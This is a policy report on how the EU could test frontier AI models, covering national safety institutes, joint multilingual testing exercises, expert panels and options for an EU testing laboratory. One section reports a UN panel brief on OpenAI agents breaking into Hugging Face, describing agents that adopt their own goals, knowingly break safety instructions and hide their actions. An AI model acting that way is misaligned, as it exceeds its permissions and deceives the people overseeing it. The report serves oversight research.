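The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long experience of measurement but has often had tight budgets. It received $10 million in March 2024, a small sum for the country where most frontier developers are based.

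CAISI also depends on voluntary access. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the tests covered or what happened when a model did badly.

Testing is voluntary, but the American government has enough influence over developers that they may not feel free to refuse. Earlier in 2026 it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Stan. This influence belongs more to the White House than to the centre's scientists, and it can change with politics. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's officials to the White House.

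### France and the other member states

France created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing bodies under the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. The four bodies are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms.

Starting this way is inexpensive because the four bodies already employ specialists in cybersecurity, statistics and product testing, and INESIA did not have to recruit a large staff or become a separate legal entity. But those specialists have other work, such as LNE's work on the Commission's cyber contract, and it may be harder to get them all onto one urgent test than in a single organisation.

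INESIA cannot compel a provider to hand over a frontier model, because the AI Act gives that power to the Commission. An institute in any other member state would be in the same position. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, but it is a regulator of AI products, not a laboratory for frontier models. Germany and Italy supported the idea of an international network of institutes in 2024, but France is the only member state that belongs to it in its own right.

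The table shows what is publicly known about the size of the national institutes. Several figures are from 2024 or 2025, when governments announced the institutes, so they are only a rough guide to current resources.

| Country | Host | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Over 100 technical staff; £120 million extra announced in October 2026 |
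| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $10 million allocated in March 2024 |
| France | Four existing public bodies | Staff of those bodies |
| Canada | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea | A public electronics research institute | At least 30 staff; 10 to 20 billion won a year |
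| Japan | A public IT agency | About 23 staff |

### How the international network shares work

These eight countries, Kenya and the EU make up the international network of institutes, which governments agreed to form in May 2024. The AI Office represents the EU and is the only member that can legally demand access to a frontier model. In late 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK Institute became its coordinator.

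The network has no laboratory of its own. Its members share work mainly through joint testing exercises. One or two institutes lead each exercise, run most of the tests and write the scoring rules, while others translate questions, check answers or repeat part of the work. The exercises are meant to improve testing methods more than to decide whether a particular model is safe. The first two used open-weight models, which every member could have run without a company's permission.

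Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found three published exercises as of October 2026 and recorded what each member did:

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests | Led and ran tests |
| United States | Led and ran tests | Commented on cyber analysis | Did not take part |
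| Japan | Not documented | Co-led and ran tests | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
| France | Not documented | Supplied a cyber test | Wrote new tasks and ran tests |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translated and analysed | Ran variations of tests |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Gave input | Ran cyber tests and analysed records |
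| Canada | Not documented | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| Kenya | Not documented | Checked answers and analysed | Wrote new tasks and analysed |

In the November 2024 pilot exercise, the three leaders tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, factual accuracy and performance in different languages. The American institute gave the model the same kind of knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. So an institute that tests only in English can easily misjudge how a model will perform in other languages.

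In February 2025 the members tested whether safeguards work across languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on Singapore's testing platform. Another AI model scored the answers, and people then checked the scores. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

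The automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15 percent). If a model answered 600 prompts in Japanese and the scorer marked 60 of the answers as harmful, reviewers would change about 113 of the 600 verdicts at that rate, nearly twice the number of failures the scorer reported. The 10 percent failure rate would therefore mean very little until people had checked the scorer's verdicts.

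The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. Scoring an agent is harder than scoring a chatbot's answer, because the scorer has to follow a long series of actions and decide where something went wrong. Automated scorers disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model used for scoring. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

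Other members used this exercise to test how much the method affected the result. South Korea changed the model's size and temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. France gave the automated scorer different instructions. These are good uses of a joint exercise, since an institute working alone can easily mistake a quirk of its own set-up for a property of the model.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

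Adan and colleagues examined whether taking part in these joint exercises enables an institute to evaluate AI independently. Their main subject is Africa, where they studied twelve evaluation projects. They added the joint exercises to see whether the same patterns appear among richer countries.

They made one record for each institute in each exercise. There are 29, because all ten members counted as participants in the first two exercises and nine in the third. Each record has a code for design:

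- **Lead:** the institute led the exercise or one of its parts, or wrote its main method, scoring rules or measures.
- **New parts:** it contributed new tasks, tools, measures or variations of the tests.
- **Language or analysis:** it only translated, checked or analysed.
- **None recorded:** the report mentions no design role.

A separate code shows whether the institute ran the main tests, ran its own tests or repeats, or has no recorded runs. The researchers also rated the evidence for each record as high, medium or low. They then combined the two kinds of control into four arrangements:

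| | The institute controls what the tests run on | Others control what the tests run on |
|---|---|---|
| **The institute designs the tests** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Others design the tests** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models and built its analysis tools. In the clearest contrast, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Lack of money does not fully explain why Kenya has no recorded runs, since Canada, a rich country, has none either. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would spread expertise more widely, though it might make the results harder to combine.

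The paper describes the AI Office as an example of a body that carries out evaluations without designing them. It reports no documented role for the Office in the first exercise and only weak evidence of some input in the second. For the third, it reports strong evidence that the Office ran cyber evaluations and helped analyse what the agents had done. It reports finding no new tasks, tools or measures from the Office in any exercise.

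By July 2025, more than a year before it gained enforcement powers, the AI Office had people who could set up and run hacking tests on AI agents, which is a mildly encouraging sign of its technical ability. Canada, Kenya and Japan have no recorded runs in the testing exercise.

But the label "execution without design" rests on one of 29 records and on a fine distinction. South Korea got credit for design partly because it varied the model's size and temperature. If the Office had changed a setting or two and the report had mentioned it, the Office might have been in the same category as South Korea.

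The records also cannot show why the Office didn't design anything. It may have lacked the expertise, or the members may have agreed to divide the work that way. The published reports probably describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and Adan and colleagues warn that a role missing from a report may still have existed. Three of the researchers coded the African projects separately and settled their differences by discussion, but they report no statistical measure of how often they agreed.

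The exercises don't test what the Office would need for enforcement either. Running a shared test with friendly institutes is much easier than testing a closed model against the provider's wishes and defending the result to the provider's lawyers. The records are also getting old, since they end in July 2025, before the Office's contractors started work.

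## Can expert panels do the work of an AI safety institute?

A panel of scientists can do several of an AI safety institute's jobs, and probably a few of them better. It cannot run a testing programme, because its members work elsewhere and share no laboratory. For seven functions of an institute, the table compares a part-time scientific panel like the EU's, a multi-stakeholder forum whose members represent different interests, and permanent technical staff.

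| Function | Part-time scientific panel | Multi-stakeholder forum | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Can design and review them, but not maintain them | Can suggest harms to test for | Yes |
| Running tests before release | Only occasionally | No | Yes |
| Handling secret information | A few members at a time | No | Yes, with security clearance |
| Interpreting results | Yes | Partly, where they concern users | Yes |
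| Setting thresholds | Can advise on the science | Can advise on what is acceptable | Can propose them |
| Warning of new risks | Yes | Yes, especially about harm already happening | Yes |
| Giving findings legitimacy | Adds scientific authority | Adds the support of affected groups | Limited without outside review |

### Building and running tests

A panel is most useful when someone is first designing a test. One virologist could write twenty good questions in a few days, and another could catch any wrong answers. Tests of AI agents are harder to build this way because most of the work is writing and maintaining software. A panel member who is available for only five days can't do that, so the panel needs staff or contractors to turn its designs into working tests.

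Panels are even less suited to running tests before a model's release. Companies have given outside evaluators as little as three days with a new model. A permanent team can postpone other work and start immediately, using software it already knows, but a professor who teaches on two of those days cannot. The Commission can appoint individual panel members for a formal evaluation, which might work well for a narrow question, such as whether a model's answers about chemistry are correct. A forum should not test models, because its members include companies that may compete with the provider.

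Permanent staff are also better placed to handle secret material. According to the European Commission, the few panel members who may read a provider's documents must first declare in writing how they will protect the data. That is workable for test results, but would be much harder for intelligence about a hostile government's cyberattacks, which agencies normally share only with people who have security clearance and a secure place to work. A forum with 179 members cannot realistically handle either kind of material.

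### Interpreting results and setting thresholds

People who have spent a year building a test tend to trust it, so an outsider is more likely to ask whether it measures what they think it measures. Suppose an institute reports that a model took over most of a simulated hospital network. A panel member who has worked on hospital security might point out that real hospitals keep their medical equipment on a separate network, so the result is weak evidence of danger to patients. A panel can do this kind of review in an afternoon without a laboratory.

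Setting a threshold involves both science and politics. Scientists can estimate how much a model raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. Whether the model's benefits justify accepting that increase is a political question, and a virologist has no more authority on it than anyone else. Under EU food law, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) estimates the risk, and the Commission and the member states decide what to allow.

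A similar division of labour would suit AI. The panel could estimate the risk, the forum could say which harms its members consider intolerable, and the Commission could decide and publish its reasons. The Commission would need to read the forum's advice carefully, though, because companies that sell AI products generally benefit from a higher threshold.

### Warning of new risks

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a recent example of how well a part-time panel can do this work. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release of 21 September, summarises the first brief by its 40 independent experts, which covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel published the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

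The UN experts' simplest explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and they did not predict a severe loss of control. They also said that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents.

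A brief like this needs evidence that others have collected, such as METR and Redwood Research's findings from OpenAI's offices. Without such evidence, a panel can warn about a type of risk but can say little about a particular model.

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's. The EU panel benefits from what he learns at the UN, but warnings from the two would not be fully independent.

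### How many full-time posts is the panel worth?

The European Commission's rules ask panel members to "dedicate the necessary effort" and set no number of paid days. The calculation below therefore uses two assumptions, 20 and 50 days a year. Fifty days is about one day a week, roughly the most outside work that many universities allow. A full-time specialist works about 220 days a year, so:

Full-time posts = members × days per member ÷ 220

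The Commission pays only three members per task. If the AI Office requested one task in each of the panel's five areas of work, with different people on each, 15 members would be paid. The table includes this case and the most generous one, in which all 60 members have paid work.

| Members with paid work | Days each | Total days | Full-time posts | Compared with 100 technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
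| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 5.5 | 5.5% |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 13.6 | 13.6% |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 50 | 750 | 3.4 | 3.4% |

The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 technical staff. To supply as many working days as they do, each of the panel's 60 members would have to work 367 days a year. The panel therefore could not match such an institute's capacity on any plausible number of paid days.

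Members' unpaid work adds some capacity. If all 60 members attended four one-day meetings a year and spent a day preparing for each, they would contribute 480 days, or just over two full-time posts. However, they would spend most of that time listening and commenting, and none of it running tests.

Counting days can understate the panel's value, because an hour with the right toxicologist may be worth more than a month of a generalist's time. The panel is also cheap. At €450 a day, a rate the Commission has often paid outside experts, 1,200 days would cost €540,000, slightly less than the annual budget of the Commission's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

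### Why use a panel at all?

The most convincing reason to use an expert panel is its breadth of expertise. The European Commission's call for panel members covers subjects ranging from economic impact analysis and fundamental rights assessments to watermarks for AI-generated content. An institute could hire a specialist in each subject, but some of these specialists would have little to do for much of the year.

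Panels can also recruit people who are unlikely to become officials. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, encouraged readers to apply by noting that the work was part-time and that members could continue their own research, as long as it was not for an AI provider. Ten of the panel's members are affiliated with ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. Another member, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Presumably, few of these people would leave their research jobs for a contract post in Brussels.

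One network supplying a sixth of the members does limit the breadth somewhat, even when those members come from different countries.

Supporters also value a panel's independence from the Commission. A professor on the panel who thinks the Commission is ignoring a dangerous model can start preparing a qualified alert without asking anyone, whereas an official would have to persuade a manager. But the Commission decides whether to renew a member's two-year term, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid annoying it. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that pressure, though fewer people might agree to serve.

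The argument that panels are quick to set up is weaker, because the European Commission took 350 days from opening its call to announcing the members. Once a panel exists, the Commission can act faster, since it can give a member a new task without a tender or a recruitment round. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep an existing panel, but not to create one in an emergency.

### What affected groups add

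A multi-stakeholder body can find problems that specialists overlook, because some of its members live with the results. For example, doctors had long known that valproate, an epilepsy drug, could cause birth defects, and its packaging carried warnings. In September 2017 the European Medicines Agency held its first public hearing, where patients and families explained that many women had never received those warnings, a problem that more laboratory work on the drug would not have revealed. The following year the EU restricted valproate's use much more tightly.

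In November the European Commission gave the forum the subject of AI companions, which may need the same treatment. A test can measure how often a chatbot encourages a user to stay in a harmful conversation, but a charity that works with lonely teenagers may know that they use the chatbot in the middle of the night, lie about their age and ignore on-screen warnings.

Outsiders can also challenge practices that experts have come to accept. EFSA used to assess pesticides partly on company studies that the public could not read. More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative on the weedkiller glyphosate that asked the EU, among other things, to rely on published studies. A 2019 law then opened much more of the evidence to the public. Outsiders had been unable to check the scientists' conclusions, though these were not necessarily wrong. The AI Office will face the same complaint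 if it bases decisions on confidential model reports and private tests.

### Does a large body give weak advice?

A group that needs everyone's agreement tends to recommend whatever nobody objects to. This is a serious worry for the Advisory Forum, where a company selling AI agents and a consumer group may agree only that agents should be "trustworthy", which is true but gives the AI Office nothing to act on.

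Panels are more useful to regulators when members vote and can disagree publicly. EFSA's panels can publish minority opinions, and EMA publishes the views of committee members who voted against a medicine. A regulator can learn more from a 12 to 9 vote, with reasons from both sides, than from a statement that every member agreed to. The forum could also report which groups supported each recommendation.

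The UN panel is some evidence that large expert groups need not be timid. Its 40 members came from all regions, yet they described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". But they are independent scientists, who can change their minds without consulting an employer or a trade association. The forum's members represent interests, so they have less room to compromise and more reason to weaken a text that would cost the people they represent money.

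### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to judge frontier models often have ties to those who build or test them. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, which leads the Commission's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, whose staff are working inside OpenAI.

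Neither appointment is improper, and the panel would be weaker without people like them. But if the AI Office asked the panel to review FAR.AI's new tests, Gleave should not take part. If it asked whether OpenAI's protections against scheming were adequate, Hobbhahn would be one of the best-qualified people in Europe to answer, but his conflict of interest would also be among the most serious. The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns a task, so it could choose someone else as rapporteur. It is less clear how conflicts would be handled when all 60 members vote on an alert.

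Unlike the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard, the panel's declaration form covers close family. But it defines close family as an expert's spouse, children and parents, so it too might miss Bak-Coleman's example of a man who gives his shares to his sister.

Rather than exclude such experts altogether, the panel could let them answer factual questions, then ask them to leave the room before the others reach a conclusion. This would be easy to arrange, and readers could see from the published declarations why an expert left.

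### What happened at the food agency

EFSA, established in 2002, has used scientific panels for more than twenty years, so its record is a better test of expert panels than the AI panel's six months of work. Outside scientists sit on EFSA's panels, and its own staff organise the work, collect data and prepare drafts.

*The 3rd Independent External Evaluation of EFSA 2011-2016* (Ludden, Godfrey and colleagues, 2018) drew on nearly 300 documents, interviews with 82 people and a survey of more than 1,600. It found that EFSA's advice was of high quality and met the needs of the officials who used it. It also argued that without EFSA, scientific advice in the EU would be more fragmented and political interference more likely. This is good evidence that part-time scientists can support a regulator's decisions over a long period.

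They also found that the arrangement might not last. EFSA relied on unpaid time from experts and from the universities and agencies that employed them. An employer that releases a toxicologist for several weeks a year still has to get that person's normal work done. EFSA also lacked a good system for prioritising tasks, and had to divide its resources between companies' applications and broader scientific questions.

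Several other sources describe the recruitment problem. William Fry's *General Food Law Regulation Still Fit for Purpose*, a law firm's summary of a Commission review, mentions difficulty attracting new panel members with enough expertise. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (2018) lists attracting excellent scientists to the panels among the aims of its proposed reform, which became law in 2019. In a 2025 submission on EFSA's performance, EUPHA, the European Public Health Association, still considered expert recruitment hard to sustain. In its *Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026), EFSA expected its fourth external evaluation in 2026. That evaluation should show whether the reform helped.

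Ludden and colleagues suggested practical remedies that the AI Office could copy now:

- Give routine work, such as parts of literature reviews, to mid-career experts through grants or contracts, so that senior scientists can concentrate on harder questions.
- Offer something to the experts' employers, such as staff exchanges or training.
- Help experts publish their work in leading journals.
- Let applicants check for conflicts of interest before they complete a full application.

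Paid research assistants would help the AI panel most. If an assistant spent three weeks collecting published results on how well a model can hack, the panel's rapporteur might need only two days to judge them.

Ingredients Network's *Agri-food stakeholders call for EFSA overhaul* describes an industry complaint that EFSA's panels lack expertise in food and feed technology. Companies that need EFSA's approval have an interest in making this complaint, but it may be partly right, because rules that keep industry scientists off a panel also deprive it of some of their knowledge. AI providers could make the same argument about the Scientific Panel.

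Independence has been as much of a problem for EFSA as workload. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined four agencies, including EFSA and EMA, and found that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA then tightened its rules. Ludden and colleagues later judged it one of the most advanced EU bodies on independence, but criticism continued. They advised EFSA to keep independence and expertise in balance and not to make its system any stricter.

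The European Parliament has continued to examine EFSA's independence and transparency. *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (Vos and Volpato, 2023), a study for the Parliament's environment committee, examined how EFSA applied its rules and whether it could improve them. The AI Office should probably expect the same argument about independence and transparency to continue for as long as the Scientific Panel exists.

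EFSA's panels also have far more staff behind them than the AI panel does. EFSA had 590 full-time posts and €164 million in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The whole AI Office has about a quarter as many people. EFSA's work ranges from pesticides to animal diseases, so the AI Office does not need 590 people. But EFSA's record is evidence for panels backed by a large permanent staff, and offers little support for using a panel in place of that staff.

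### What happened at the medicines agency

EMA depends more heavily on national governments. Two national medicines agencies normally lead the assessment of a new drug, and EMA pays them from the fee the company pays. A committee with a member from each EU country then gives an opinion, and the Commission decides whether the drug can go on sale. EMA has roughly 900 staff and can call on several thousand outside experts, many of whom work for national agencies.

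This network is strong because most of its assessors have permanent jobs. A national agency can assign a team of chemists, doctors and statisticians to a drug for months, which no part-time panel could do. However, the payments have not always covered the work. A Commission evaluation published in 2019 found that fees did not always match the agencies' costs, and the EU has since introduced a fee system based on those costs.

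Brexit showed how dependent the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was on particular countries. British regulators had been leading the assessment of many medicines, and EMA had to transfer more than 370 of these medicines to agencies in other countries. The transfer worked because those agencies employed people who could do the same job. The AI Office could not rely on finding replacements this way, because few member states have a public team that tests frontier models. If France withdrew its specialists from a shared project, Spain or Poland might have nobody to replace them.

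In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a drug called Hopveus, because an expert whom EMA had consulted had a conflict of interest. EMA then had to reconsider how it chose experts for other drugs. An AI provider facing a large fine would check the interests of everyone who had advised the Commission, so the Commission could lose a case because of a careless appointment, even if its technical evidence was strong enough to win.

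### Can a regulator manage without a laboratory?

EFSA and EMA mostly judge the results of studies that companies run and submit, rather than testing products themselves. A defender of the AI panel could reasonably ask why AI should be different.

Food and medicines regulators can rely on rules about how companies conduct their studies. Many safety studies must follow Good Laboratory Practice, an international standard for planning, recording and reporting them, and national inspectors visit laboratories to check compliance. Since 2021, companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, which makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. AI testing has no established equivalent of either requirement. A provider could run a hacking test five times and report only the lowest score, and a panel might not find out.

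The AI Office could adopt the notification rule without building anything. If providers had to register each major safety test before running it, the panel could ask about any result that never appeared. This would make the panel's reviews of company documents much more useful, though someone would still have to repeat a few tests to check the reported results.

The other difference is time. EMA can spend up to 210 days assessing a drug, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and William Fry reports that authorising a feed additive or novel food can take up to nine months. The drug doesn't change while it is being assessed, but an AI company may replace its best model two or three times in that period. A panel that worked at EMA's pace would therefore often finish after most customers had moved on to another model.

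## Should the EU set up a testing institute of its own?

An expert panel cannot test models week after week, so the EU also needs full-time testers. Some could be public staff, while others could work for contractors, universities or national institutes. How much of the work public bodies should keep depends on the test.

### Which tests need public staff?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied who checks companies in nine risky industries, including aviation, medical software and accounting. They call all such checks audits, including tests of AI models. Public bodies did more of the work themselves when an audit was "critical", which depends on four things:

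- how sensitive the information is
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
- how uncertain the risk is
- how badly a failure could harm people outside the company

For less critical audits, efficiency matters more, so the choice of auditor depends on who already has the skills, staff and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. In the United States, aviation officials write the rules, collect evidence and judge it. Radio devices are numerous and rarely dangerous, so officials leave the checks to private auditors and oversee only those auditors.

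The paper divides an audit into three tasks that different people can do: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. For example, the Commission could buy a hacking test from a company, then have its own staff run it and interpret the results.

For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks. Private evaluators, under public oversight, could run standard benchmarks and review how companies manage risk.

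The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the paper shows who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well those arrangements work. The paper also scores industries from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors like those above, and advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The lower figure is close to that for financial securities (1.5), and the higher one exceeds that for cybersecurity at nuclear plants (2.66). Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore reach opposite conclusions with this method. The criteria are more useful for comparing one AI test with another.

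### Three tests compared

The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| | Nuclear weapons test | Hacking test | Manipulation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of information | Very high | High if the model finds new flaws | Low |
| Cost of verification | High: needs experts with security clearance | High: needs software and computing power | High: needs hundreds of participants |
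| Severity of risk | Catastrophic but unlikely | Serious, with real incidents already | Uncertain, but could affect many people |
| Available skill | Almost all in governments | Many private firms | Mostly universities |
| Who should run it | Public staff with clearance | Public staff, using some bought tests | A university or contractor |

An evaluator who marks a model's solution to a nuclear weapon design problem has to know the correct answer, which is a state secret. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models. France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, so the French state probably employs most of the people in the EU who could mark such a test. It may not want to share what they know with an EU body, but French officials could run the test at their own secure site and tell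 the AI Office only how well the model did.

Hacking skills are much easier to buy. But a model might find an unknown flaw in hospital software during a test, and the tester could exploit or sell it. Public staff should therefore run the most advanced tests, especially on unreleased models. The team could reuse its software on every new model, so there would be enough work to justify permanent posts.

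In a manipulation study, researchers might ask 1,000 people to discuss a political question with a model, then check a month later whether their opinions had changed. This takes psychologists, volunteers and an ethics committee, all of which a university already has. Many people would also be uneasy if a government ran political persuasion experiments on its own citizens. Public staff could set the research question and check the statistics without meeting the participants.

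### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to audit AI. They scaled the number of officials in other industries to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The estimate is 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity.

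The paper presents these figures as rough, and they are now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have revenue of about $100 billion a year, according to *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026). The same calculation would now give at least four times as many staff, although the number of models that need testing has grown much less than revenue.

A better way to estimate the staff an EU institute would need is to count the tests it would run. If ten providers each released four models a year, and four people spent four weeks testing each model for one risk, that would take 640 weeks of work. At 44 working weeks a year, this is about 15 full-time posts. Testing for all four risks that get special attention in EU practice would take about 58 posts. With security staff, managers and engineers to maintain the software, the total might be 80 to 100, close to the size of the UK AI Security Institute's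 technical staff.

The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, who also have to read companies' reports and prepare enforcement cases. The EU therefore probably needs at least 50 more testers, wherever they work.

### Five places to put them

| Option | Political independence | Legal powers | Hiring | Speed | Cost | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger AI Office | Low | Already in force | EU pay rules | Months | Low | Needs better facilities |
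| Separate EU agency | Highest | Needs a new law | EU pay rules | Four years or more | Highest | Could be built in from the start |
| Laboratory in the Joint Research Centre | Low to moderate | Can use the Commission's | EU pay rules, but has scientists already | One or two years | Moderate | Some secure sites already |
| Network of national institutes | Independent of the Commission, but not of governments | None over providers | National rules, sometimes more flexible | Uneven | Shared | Close ties to national agencies |
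| Standards taskforce | Moderate | Advisory | Part-time experts | Months | Very low | Weak |

#### A larger AI Office

Expanding the AI Office would be quickest, because it needs no new law. A drive to recruit 40 contract staff should bring the Office to about 165 people, according to Forkast. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, Transformer reported.

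Adding posts at the Office won't help much if people leave, and at least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. The Office is also part of the Commission, so its managers could quietly drop a test that was likely to cause a trade dispute.

#### A separate EU agency

An agency with its own budget and a director on a fixed term would be harder to pressure. It could test models and recommend measures but leave the final decision to the Commission, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs. Giving it wide discretion to order changes itself would be legally riskier, because the EU's top court has restricted this kind of delegation since 1958.

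But agencies take years to create. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021. The agency started work in July 2025 and will not supervise financial firms directly until 2028. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed in early 2027 would start work in early 2031.

Governments would also compete to host the new agency. When the European Medicines Agency had to leave London, Amsterdam and Milan tied in the final vote, and Amsterdam won when ministers drew lots. The new agency would not solve the pay problem either, because EU agencies normally use the same staff rules as the Commission.

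#### A laboratory in the Joint Research Centre

The Commission already has a similar body for online platforms, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which it opened in Seville in April 2023 as part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The Centre's data scientists and social scientists study how platforms' algorithms recommend and moderate content, and help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act. It opened five months after that law entered into force and four months before the largest platforms had to comply, whereas an agency could not have been ready in time.

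The Centre is small, and the Commission rarely explains what the Centre contributed to a case, so outsiders cannot easily judge its work. The Centre is better evidence that the Commission can set up a laboratory quickly than that such a laboratory would do good work.

An AI laboratory in the JRC would have several advantages. Its staff would belong to the Commission, so they could presumably take part in a formal evaluation without the appointment procedure for outside experts. The JRC also has nuclear laboratories with experience of handling sensitive material. It answers to a different commissioner from the AI Office, which would give testers some distance from enforcement, though both ultimately answer to the same president.

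Two smaller projects could provide some of the groundwork. The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) describes a €1.5 million project to develop procedures and train national authorities to check finished AI products. By the end of 2026, the JRC and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are also due to build a secure platform where public bodies and companies can test AI for defending computer networks. The Commission says this work requires different skills from evaluating models under the AI Act, but a simulated power station could be useful for both.

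#### A network of national institutes

France already has an institute, and on 8 June 2026 Germany decided to set one up. Germany's National Security Council wants the institute to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and develop common standards with other countries. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the German institute is modelled on the British one.

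Much about Germany's AI security institute remains undecided. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Wählisch thinks the location matters far less than the institute's mandate, how it works with other agencies, and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for a GmbH, a type of limited company, on grounds of pay and flexibility.

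A national institute that pays well could also help the EU, because governments can lend experts to the Commission while continuing to pay their salaries. A German institute, for example, could send an engineer to Brussels or a JRC laboratory for two years, and the EU's pay rules would matter much less.

Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But national institutes have interests of their own. The French institute might find it awkward to publish damaging results about Mistral, a French AI company. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm wants the new institutes to help their governments obtain American frontier models. This is a reasonable goal, but an institute asking a company for access has a reason not to criticise it.

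#### A standards taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, November 2024) proposed a smaller body of independent researchers within the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum. They would regularly update testing standards, approve outside evaluators, and check the methods and results of particular evaluations.

The standards would have four aims: a result should be correct for the conditions of the test, it should be informative about the real world, other people should be able to reproduce it, and they should be able to run the test on different computers without rebuilding it. Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 show why the second aim matters. They measured how readily the model agreed to produce harmful content but did not account for how cheaply anyone could remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

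A taskforce could improve other organisations' tests for very little money. Paskov and colleagues also warn that it could struggle to recruit, be slowed by procedure, discourage new evaluators, or give people a false sense of security. A taskforce would complement a laboratory but not replace one, since someone still has to run the tests. The AI Office has since taken on part of the proposed job by developing criteria for evaluators that providers hire.

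### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

In July 2026 the Commission promised a call for proposals to establish an EU "evaluation capacity" for AI models, a plan that does not quite match any of these options. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks. Providers could use it as the outside evaluator that the Code of Practice requires, and it would also warn of new risks and support the AI Office's work.

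The European Commission says this capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, so it could not certify that a model complies with the AI Act. It seems more like a publicly supported European evaluator than the UK institute.

That would still be valuable. But an organisation that works for providers would be a poor choice to investigate them, and is unlikely to be where models are tested for nuclear weapons risks. Even if the plan works well, the AI Office will need testers who don't work for the companies it supervises.

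### Promoting AI and policing it

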